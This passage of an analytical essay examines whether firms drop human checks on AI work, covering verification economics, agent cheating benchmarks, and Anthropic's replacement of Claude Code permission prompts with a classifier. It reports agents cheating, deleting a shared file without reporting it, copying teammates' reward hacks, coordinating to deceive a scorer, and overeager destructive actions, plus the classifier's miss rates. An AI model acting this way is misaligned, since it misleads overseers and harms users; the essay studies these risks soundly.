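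The evidence on scattering is weaker. The researchers argue that the effect appears only in the APQC data because people who do the work wrote those sequences. That is plausible, but the size of the estimate depends on how strictly they match steps to O\*NET tasks. It is negative at all eleven levels of strictness they tried but ranges from −0.63 to −0.11.

A language model that orders tasks might put similar ones next to each other because they sound alike. Since AI tends to be used for similar tasks, this alone could produce runs of AI steps. To test the model's ordering, the researchers shuffled the steps in 345 processes from APQC and asked the same model to restore them. It ordered 70% of neighbouring pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and reproduced the full sequence in 24% of cases. On computer records of real cases, including traffic fines, hospital care and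 travel expenses, it ordered 79% of all pairs of activities correctly.

The model clearly does more than guess, but it makes mistakes that matter for this kind of study. In one set of travel expense records, it put "Request Payment" first, apparently mistaking it for the employee's request, when it was the second-to-last step. Its accuracy on those records was no better than chance. Different prompts gave similar results for the three predictions, but that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because the model's orderings of the APQC processes agreed with each other much more than with the real order.

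An occupation's task list may not be a workflow. A doctor's list includes examining patients and doing research, which are hardly steps in one process. The researchers repeated the comparison with only frequent tasks, using twelve definitions of "frequent". The average run was longer than the shuffled average under eleven of them, but clearly outside the random range under only four.

None of the data show whether anyone verified the AI's output. Anthropic's labels distinguish conversations where people delegate a task from those where they work through it with the AI, but a person received the answer in either case. The paper therefore counts both as AI use. For delegated tasks alone, the neighbour effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. The tests are good evidence that people use AI for neighbouring steps, as the model predicts, but they don't show that firms are dropping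 the checks between those steps. The paper also stresses that its findings are associations, not causal effects.

### If the final check misses some errors

In the model, the final check catches every failure, wherever in the chain it happened. Demirer and colleagues don't work out what happens when the check misses some. To calculate this, we can assume that the checker catches 90% of bad outputs and that people make no errors when they do a step by hand.

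In the three-step chain, about 257 of every 1,000 attempts are good and 743 are bad. The checker rejects most of the bad ones but lets 74 through, so she accepts 331 in all. At four minutes per attempt, each accepted output takes an average of 12.1 minutes, compared with 15.6 if the checker were perfect. But about 22% of the accepted outputs are bad, compared with 1.1% under the step-by-step assignment, where the AI does only step 3.

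| Arrangement | Share of bad outputs caught | Minutes per accepted output | Bad share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 100% | 35.4 | 0% |
| Step by step | 90% | 35.4 | 1.1% |
| Chain | 100% | 15.6 | 0% |
| Chain | 90% | 12.1 | 22% |
| Chain | 50% | 6.4 | 59% |

A lax check therefore looks like a saving. The checker spends just as long on each attempt but sends less work back, so the same wages produce more finished cases. The saving over a perfect checker exactly equals the share of bad outputs, because it is the time that redoing them would have taken. A manager who compares two checkers by cases completed per hour will prefer the laxer one.

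Bad checking can even distort the comparison between people and AI. At step 2, a person needs six minutes, and AI with a perfect check needs 11.7. If the checker catches fewer than about 60% of the failures, AI appears faster than a person even when that step is considered on its own, although its work is no better.

Whether the firm loses by dropping the checks depends on who pays for the bad outputs. If a checker would catch 90% of errors, dropping the checks saves 23 minutes per case and adds about 21 bad outputs per 100 cases. The firm loses only if each extra bad output costs it more than about 109 minutes of a worker's time. If other people bear that cost, dropping the checks is cheaper for the firm however much harm the bad outputs do.

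The chain performs so badly here mainly because the AI does step 2, more than because there are fewer checks. The AI is very poor at that step, and the firm would not have given it the step without the chain. If the AI did all three steps and the same checker looked at each one separately, about 20% of the outputs would still be bad.

When the AI is reliable at every step, one check at the end can be nearly as safe as checking each step. In the earlier workflow of ten steps at 99%, a checker who catches 90% of errors leaves 1.0% of outputs bad if she checks every step and 1.05% if she checks only the end. The rates are close because each error gets one chance of being caught either way. A firm with such an agent could reasonably drop the intermediate checks, which would save about nine minutes per case.

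This argument assumes that errors from early steps are as easy to see at the end as errors from the last step, but the wrong kettle in the refund shop was harder to see. If the final checker catches only half of the errors from the first nine steps, the bad share rises from about 1% to between 4% and 5%. The checker could recheck the earlier steps, but that takes time. In the three-step example, the chain would cost more than the step-by-step assignment if the final check took just over nine minutes instead of four, and verifying step 1 alone takes 25 minutes.

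The firm may also stop employing anyone who could recheck the intermediate steps. Demirer and colleagues also present a long-run version of their model, in which firms can redesign jobs and wages depend on the skills each job requires. A chain requires only the skill to verify its last step, so the firm may be able to hire someone cheaper. Suppose doing a step takes three units of skill and verifying one takes one unit. Moving to the chain then cuts the time by 56% and the wage bill by 84%, even if the firm would otherwise split the step-by-step work among specialists with no handoff costs. They don't test this part of the model, because they think firms have not yet had time to reorganise this way.

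### Giving people fewer steps and more time

The chaining model builds on economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In Kremer's theory, the qualities of a product's tasks multiply, so one bad task can ruin everything else. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, illustrates this with a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. A failed step is less serious in the chaining model, because the worker notices it and has the AI try again. An error the worker misses is closer to Kremer's case, since it can ruin the finished product.

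In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Suppose she splits four hours evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes over one task and does it only as well as she did, she can spend all four hours on the other, and the quality of the product doubles.

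Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when firms automate only part of a job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. They therefore think that common forecasts, which count how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate how many people it will displace. Like Demirer and colleagues, they find that automation can come in jumps and that a firm may need to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. But their result depends on how workers redistribute their time, not on the order of the steps.

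Automation could improve oversight if checking is among the tasks that remain, because a worker who no longer does steps 1 and 2 would have time to examine the final output properly. But the firm has to leave her that time. In the chaining model, the firm minimises labour costs, so it stops paying for the time she no longer spends on those steps.

More time also helps only if the checker can find information the AI didn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes decisions with AI advice and treats that advice as independent evidence, even when it rests on information she already has. If the overlap is severe, her involvement makes decisions worse as soon as the AI is more capable than she is. The model covers advice, not checking, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary of a case could have a similar problem and would do better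 with the original records.

A firm could use part of the saving for a second reviewer, who checks everything the first one accepts. If this reviewer also catches 90% of bad outputs, and doesn't tend to miss the same ones, the bad share in the three-step chain falls from 22% to 2.8%. Staff time rises from 12.1 to 20.2 minutes per case, which is still far below the 35.4 of the step-by-step assignment. But a firm that only minimises its own costs will pay for the second reviewer only if each bad output costs it more than the equivalent of about 41 minutes of staff time.

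## Whether competition pushes firms to use work that nobody has verified

The chaining model explains why a firm might drop the checks inside a workflow, but in that model the firm always keeps a check at the end. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that competition gives firms a reason to drop the final check too.

The three economists argue that AI lowers the cost of producing work faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes an experienced person's time and many mistakes take months or years to appear. AI can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. A firm that uses this work anyway keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the harm. Using unverified work is then *privately rational*, meaning that the firm gains from it even if the total harm is greater than the saving.

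### Two costs and four zones

In the model, every task has a cost to automate, *A*, and a cost to verify, *V*:

*A* = *i* / *K*

*V* = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *i* is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to the AI. The checker earns a wage *w* and has experience *S*, and *t* is the time before a mistake becomes visible. Some programming errors show up within milliseconds, while an investor may need years to learn that a company was a bad investment.

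A firm gives a task to AI if *A* is below the wage. It can afford to verify the result if *V* is below its verification budget, the most it will pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones, and an ordinary business might have tasks in each.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Can the firm afford to verify? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Copying invoice details into a database, which a clerk can compare with the original in seconds |
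| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Recommending which foreign market to enter, where a bad choice may take years to show |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Repairing a pipe, which either still leaks or doesn't |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Winning the trust of a client who might leave in ten years |

The formula for *V* is open to question because it includes waiting time in the cost of a check. If a mistake takes twice as long to appear, the check costs twice as much, even if the checker spends the same hour reading. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for an auditor whom a client can sue, but much less sense for an employee who approves a plan and has moved to another job by the time it fails.

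Greater expertise doesn't necessarily make checks cheaper either. In the model, an expert with twice the experience needs half the time to check the work, but if she earns 2.8 times as much, each check still costs 40% more.

The paper's central quantity is the *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply than people minus the share that people can afford to verify. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that AI does more cheaply and that people can also afford to verify. Suppose AI is cheaper for six of a firm's ten tasks and the firm can afford to verify six, but only three are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet three tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone because AI does them more cheaply and the firm can't afford to verify them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can mislead in this way, but they use it because they expect the gap and the Runaway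 Risk Zone to grow together in practice.

They then calculate the harm from unverified work:

*X* = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*

*L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share of it that people can reliably verify, and *τ* is alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intended, from 0 to 1. *X* is the unverified work that isn't what people intended. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people verify half of them and alignment is 0.9, then *X* is 10% of the 500 unverified jobs, or 50 jobs. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work looks like good work when it arrives.

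### When a firm gains by not checking

Suppose an agent's work is faulty in one job out of 20, and each fault does $100 of harm, or $5 per job on average. A check that catches every fault costs $2 per job. The check is worth paying for, and a firm that bore all the harm would keep it. But if the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, dropping the check saves it $2 per job and costs it $1, while other people lose $4.

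Competition makes skipping the check harder to resist. A rival that skips it can lower its price by up to $1 per job without earning less than before. A firm that keeps checking then loses customers, unless they can tell which work has been checked and are willing to pay more for it.

With these numbers, though, a firm keeps the check as long as it bears more than 40% of the harm, so an externality weakens the reason to check without necessarily removing it. The paper similarly finds that a firm that bears less than the full harm checks too little, but that checking disappears entirely only as the firm's share approaches zero. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking also helps others, who can reuse its tools and learn from its mistakes, so even a firm that bears all the harm from its own errors may invest too little in better ways of checking.

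Using unverified work isn't always a market failure, either. If the check cost $6 instead of $2, even a firm that paid for every fault would be right to skip it. Hammer's manufacturer was probably in this position with its inexpensive purchases.

### Fewer people who can check

The paper gives two reasons why verification may become more expensive over time. Catalini and colleagues call the first the *Missing Junior Loop*. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work themselves, and that is the work firms give to AI first. In the simplest version of the model, a person's experience settles at:

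*S* = (routine work + deliberate practice) / *d*

where *d* is the rate at which experience fades. If someone spends 60% of her time on routine work, does no deliberate practice and loses a tenth of her experience each year, she levels off at the equivalent of six years. If AI takes over two-thirds of the routine work, she levels off at two years, and at the same wage each check costs three times as much. The decline is slow, however. Half of it takes about seven years, so a firm that stops training juniors today has plenty of time to enjoy the savings first.

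There is evidence for the early part of this process. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or grew where AI mostly assisted people. They also cite Beane's finding that robotic surgery left trainees with less to do and that some had to find unofficial ways to practise.

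The employment study found fewer jobs for beginners, but it is too early to observe the resulting shortage of experts. The equation also assumes that only routine work and deliberate practice add to experience, so checking teaches the checker nothing. But a junior employee who spends her days finding errors in AI drafts may learn quite a lot, particularly if a senior colleague explains the ones she missed.

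The second reason is the *Codifier's Curse*. When experts correct an AI system's work, they also produce data that developers can use to train the next version. Each expert has a reason to accept this job, because if she refuses, someone with similar knowledge will probably be paid to do it instead, but together the experts make their own expertise less scarce.

The closest evidence comes from a study of customer-support staff by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which Catalini and colleagues cite for a different point. An AI assistant trained on past support conversations helped beginners far more than experienced staff, which the researchers interpreted as the software passing on the best workers' methods. This is roughly how the curse is supposed to begin, but the study doesn't show that the experts lost their jobs or that anyone became worse at checking. It also found signs that the assistant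 helped people learn, which is some evidence against the Missing Junior Loop.

A firm that stops having experts correct its agents also stops collecting those corrections as training data. A firm that wants the data therefore has a reason to keep paying for checks, at least for a while.

### What falling AI costs change

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has strong evidence that AI work is getting cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the cost of scoring 75% on one of these benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science called GPQA Diamond, fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18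 months. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the price of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another. All of these figures are for a fixed level of performance, so a firm that keeps switching to the best model may not see its bill fall.

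Even at the lower rate, producing an answer soon costs much less than checking it. If a clerk paid $24 an hour spends one minute checking each answer, the check costs 40 cents. That was 57% of the total cost when an answer cost 30 cents to produce, and it is 99.9% at 0.04 cents per answer.

But dropping the check saves the firm the same 40 cents in both cases. With cheaper AI, a rival that doesn't check could charge about a thousandth as much as a firm that does, instead of a little less than half. Cheap answers also encourage firms to order far more of them, and the supply of experienced checkers doesn't grow to match. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

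Epoch's figures cover only one of the two costs. Determining whether the gap is widening would also require measuring, year after year, how long people take to verify the same kind of work.

### How often agents cheat

The harm from unverified work also depends on how agents behave when nobody checks. The security company Gray Swan tests one kind of bad behaviour, cheating to complete an ordinary task, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

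| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

We can estimate what this spread could mean for a firm by putting the cheating rates into the formula for *X* in place of 1 − *τ*. If agents do 1,000 jobs and people verify half of them, four bad jobs would go unnoticed with GPT-6.2 Astra and 314 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The firm would have to verify more than 99% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's work to get down to four. So the choice of model could easily matter more than the share of work that people check.

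This comparison is rough because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which most office tasks may not, and because the results are uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Agents can also do bad work without cheating, as the refund shop's agent did when it chose the wrong kettle by mistake.

Catalini and colleagues predict that alignment will decline as the measurability gap widens, unless people put more effort into oversight. In their model, it settles at:

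*τ* = *T* / (*T* + *η* × *G*)

*T* is the time people spend on oversight, *G* is the gap, and *η* is how sensitive the agents are to the gap. When *η* is 1 and *G* is 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if *T* is 0.1 and at 0.56 if *T* is 0.5.

Gray Swan's results don't show a decline. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But this doesn't refute the equation, because developers may have put more work into preventing cheating. Until someone measures oversight, sensitivity and the gap separately, almost any result will be consistent with the equation.

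### Reasons for firms to keep checking

The argument depends on people outside the firm bearing much of the harm, and often they don't. One of the paper's examples is Zillow Offers, an American business that bought houses using prices set by an algorithm. The algorithm systematically overvalued the houses, but Zillow owned them, took the losses and closed the business in 2021. The paper also cites the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. These fit the theory better, since much of the cost fell on people who had never bought or sold one.

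Many of the errors that users notice are also fairly minor. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. In the site's analysis, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an AI classifier rates about 79% of these incidents as harmless or easily recoverable and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and they provide little evidence about the errors that matter most for the theory, which are the ones that users don't notice and so can't report.

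Customers and insurers may also demand proof that someone has checked the work. Catalini and colleagues largely agree. They expect some firms to stop selling software and start selling guaranteed results, with compensation if an agent gets something wrong. A customer who can't judge the work can still compare guarantees, and a firm that offers one has to pay for its own errors, so competition would then encourage checking. They also expect heavily regulated industries such as finance and healthcare to be the last to delegate fully.

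A guarantee helps only if the customer discovers the fault before the guarantee expires, and it doesn't protect people outside the contract. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer who bought the service has no reason to complain. Liability rules could make the firm that sold the service pay in such cases, but only if the applicant can find out what happened.

### Whether AI can do the checking

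Verification could also become cheap because AI does it. Some work is already far easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can confirm that a formal mathematical proof is correct, regardless of how the AI found it. For other kinds of work, a firm could have a second AI system review the first one's output. In the paper's model, the cost of such a review declines with the price of computing, so it eventually falls below any human wage.

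Catalini and colleagues reply that AI systems with similar designs and training share blind spots. In the three-step chain, if the second reviewer had missed exactly the same errors as the first, 22% of the accepted outputs would have been bad, instead of 2.8%. The firm would still have a record of every accepted output passing two reviews.

Errors shared between models are a serious problem, but the paper assumes the size of the problem without estimating it from data. It multiplies the rate at which alignment declines by a "correlation penalty" much greater than 1. Catalini and colleagues recommend using models from different developers to make shared errors less likely.

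Experiments have found that agents can pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

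Vaid's results show that agents' errors can come in clusters, but not that the reviewer has the same blind spot. The AI reviewer rejected the cheat in the relevant experiment, and it might well reject the copies. Faisal describes a more worrying case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A check that catches careless agents may not catch those that are trying to get past it.

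Firms can measure how much an AI reviewer misses without having people check everything. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to detect cheating by models in its tests. To estimate how much cheating the monitor would miss, the institute ran it on examples that people had identified by hand. It treats the amount of cheating the monitor finds as a lower bound. An AI reviewer's miss rate is best compared with that of human reviewers, who also miss errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did.

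The paper's definitions also make it hard for verification ever to become cheap. Once a check becomes measurable, as when programmers turn it into an automated test, the paper classifies it as execution, so the only checks still called verification are those that only people can do. This is hard to reconcile with the Codifier's Curse. If experts' corrections can teach an AI system to do their work, they can presumably also teach it to check that work.

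### From one firm to the whole economy

A firm's records can show that it dropped a check, how many known errors followed and who paid for them, but not whether undetected errors are building up across thousands of firms. Catalini and colleagues predict that such errors could build up into a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output is high but people benefit little from it. This result depends partly on how their model subtracts all harmful agent work, *X*, from what the economy can consume or invest. Whether real errors would do that much damage is an open question that case studies of individual firms can't answer.

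Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of the argument in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which describes a "production web". In his scenario, companies hand their management and then their production to AI, because those that do outcompete the rest. These companies come to trade mainly with each other, and people can no longer understand or control what they do. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, although nobody intended this.

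Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scenario still depends largely on AI systems that don't do what their owners want, because owners with trustworthy AI advisers would hear about the danger in time to respond. That seems right, but a warning may not be enough if the first company to slow down loses its business to the others.

Dan Hendrycks based his version on evolution. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that AI systems differ, that developers carry features of successful systems into new ones, and that competition affects which systems spread. He argues that this process will favour systems that behave selfishly, for example by deceiving people or gaining power over them.

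Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is closer to the domestication of animals, because developers and customers can choose systems for their obedience. They agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Gray Swan's results partly support the comparison with domestication, since a buyer can now choose a model that cheats in less than 1% of test runs. But buyers can only select against cheating that someone detects. If firms stop verifying the work, they will choose whichever system appears to do best, and that might be one that cheats without being caught.

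*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, extends the argument to culture and government. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to pay some attention to what people want. If AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Christiano's objection also applies, because voters and shareholders with trustworthy AI advisers could try to stop the process while they still had influence. Company records could show part of this process, such as a firm replacing most of its staff and then ignoring complaints from those who remain, but not that a government had stopped listening to its citizens because it no longer needed their taxes.

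## Permission prompts in Claude Code: from approving each action to an automated check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. By December 2026, an automated check approved most of these actions by default. Figures Anthropic published over this period show that many users had stopped using the checkpoint well before the company replaced it. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the change, but much of it is detailed enough to examine.

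The permission requests, or *prompts*, exist because a coding agent works on its user's computer, often with access to systems that other people also use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives examples from the company's internal log of mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. Others uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour *overeager* because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

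In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so if the company measured both the same way, the rejection rate fell by more than half in five months.

The same users rejected 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. Before starting a task, the agent can present a plan that describes how it will do the whole task. People clearly still say no when they have something to decide. But many probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

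### Why people stop reading the prompts

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in factories and aircraft four decades earlier. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves people with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and makes both harder. Experiments had found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Some plants tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

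Unlike a plant operator, a Claude Code user can't overlook a prompt, because the agent stops until she answers. But she can still approve it without reading it, and the log then records her approval much as the operator's log recorded the numbers. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and she answers 100 a day, she will see a dangerous one about every ten working days, and approving the other 999 unread will do no harm.

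Bainbridge also noticed that firms install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge those decisions. A programmer who asks an agent to do something she doesn't know how to do is in a similar position. She may need several minutes to find out what an unfamiliar command does, but only a second to approve it.

Having other work to do makes this worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that complacency, or monitoring an automated system too little, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Gans and Goldfarb's worker could use the time a machine saved her to do her remaining tasks better, but an agent's user is more likely to use it for other work, perhaps with a second agent, which leaves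 her less attention for the first agent's prompts.

### How users removed the prompts themselves

Claude Code users could also avoid the prompts by running the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. But they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and any task that needed the network broke the isolation. Another option was to skip permission checks altogether, which took no effort but left users without protection.

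Experienced users gave the agent full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more. Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. The company takes this as a sign that experienced users were still supervising.

That is plausible, but less reassuring given why users interrupted. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Others already had enough help, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these reasons concern getting the work done. Users who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, since they can reject the next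 action instead.

The agent provides some oversight itself by stopping to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking questions helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, and the refund shop's agent did not recognise this when it chose the wrong kettle.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. For 5% the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules that were practically as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

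The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remained after users had exempted the actions they found most tedious to approve. Those remaining prompts probably deserved a little more thought than average. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, a commentary from spring 2026, argues that too many requests make people less safe because users respond by approving without thinking, exempting more commands or turning the prompts off.

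The prompts also caused long delays. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about the company's customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. A single prompt at 10:05 would have taken the engineer seconds to answer but could have delayed everything until morning. Hammer's insurance applications had also spent most of their time waiting.

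The engineer, Kai Zhou, had begun building a replacement for the prompts at Nuro before Anthropic offered one. His prototype had a small AI model approve the routine 90% of actions and send the sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers hated approving actions one by one, but the company considered skipping the checks too dangerous.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's replacement, *auto mode*, leaves most approvals to a *classifier*, a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Actions that only read information skip this check, as do some routine changes that the user can review and undo later. The classifier checks most other actions before they take effect.

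The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the decision. It also leaves out the results of the agent's earlier actions, because these may contain text from outsiders. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks one from a list, the classifier can't determine whether that job is the user's.

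The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and errs towards blocking. The classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision only if the filter flags the action. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its own employees and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
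| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage eliminates about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the miss rate. Anthropic could have kept the lower miss rate by accepting far more interruptions, so the 17% miss rate partly reflects how much interruption the company thought users would tolerate. The clerk who approves refunds faces a similar trade-off between speed and caution, but in Claude Code, Anthropic makes that choice for all users.

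When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person, or the session ends if the agent is running without a user interface. That person may not have followed the work for hours. Bainbridge reported that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, and that someone who must act quickly has minimal information.

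The sample has only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so with sampling error alone the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee rejected or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approved every action. The company called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

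### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Whether auto mode makes people less safe depends on how carefully they would otherwise have checked. To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

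The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping the human prompt alongside auto mode would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 16. Catalini and colleagues worry that AI reviewers share blind spots. Here, people and an AI reviewer seem to have shared some too, although six cases are too few to be sure.

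The testers also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the refund clerk spent twenty seconds on each prompt, she would reach her fiftieth in about 17 minutes.

Approval fatigue explains why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed 83% near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, or lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger. They also had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake couldn't destroy anything they valued. A developer who sees the name of her company's customer database in a command might react differently. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and real developers have more distractions.

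Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. If such a careful minority exists, auto mode would make those people less safe even if it protected the average user.

The published comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked every action would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode doesn't come close to blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier test on different actions.

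These objections probably can't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Even if real developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted on his blog that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't work. He also pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to attacks.

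### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

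This addresses the main weakness of the tester study, because these people were doing their own work. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the result depends on how often each kind is flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then in 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making manual approval slightly safer. Without the flagging rates, the figures don't show which mode was safer overall.

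The comparison may be biased in both directions. Auto mode sessions run longer, giving the agent more chances to do damage in each one, so the lower figure may understate auto mode's advantage. But users chose their own mode, and some kept manual approval because their work was more dangerous, which alone could put more of the serious accidents in the manual group.

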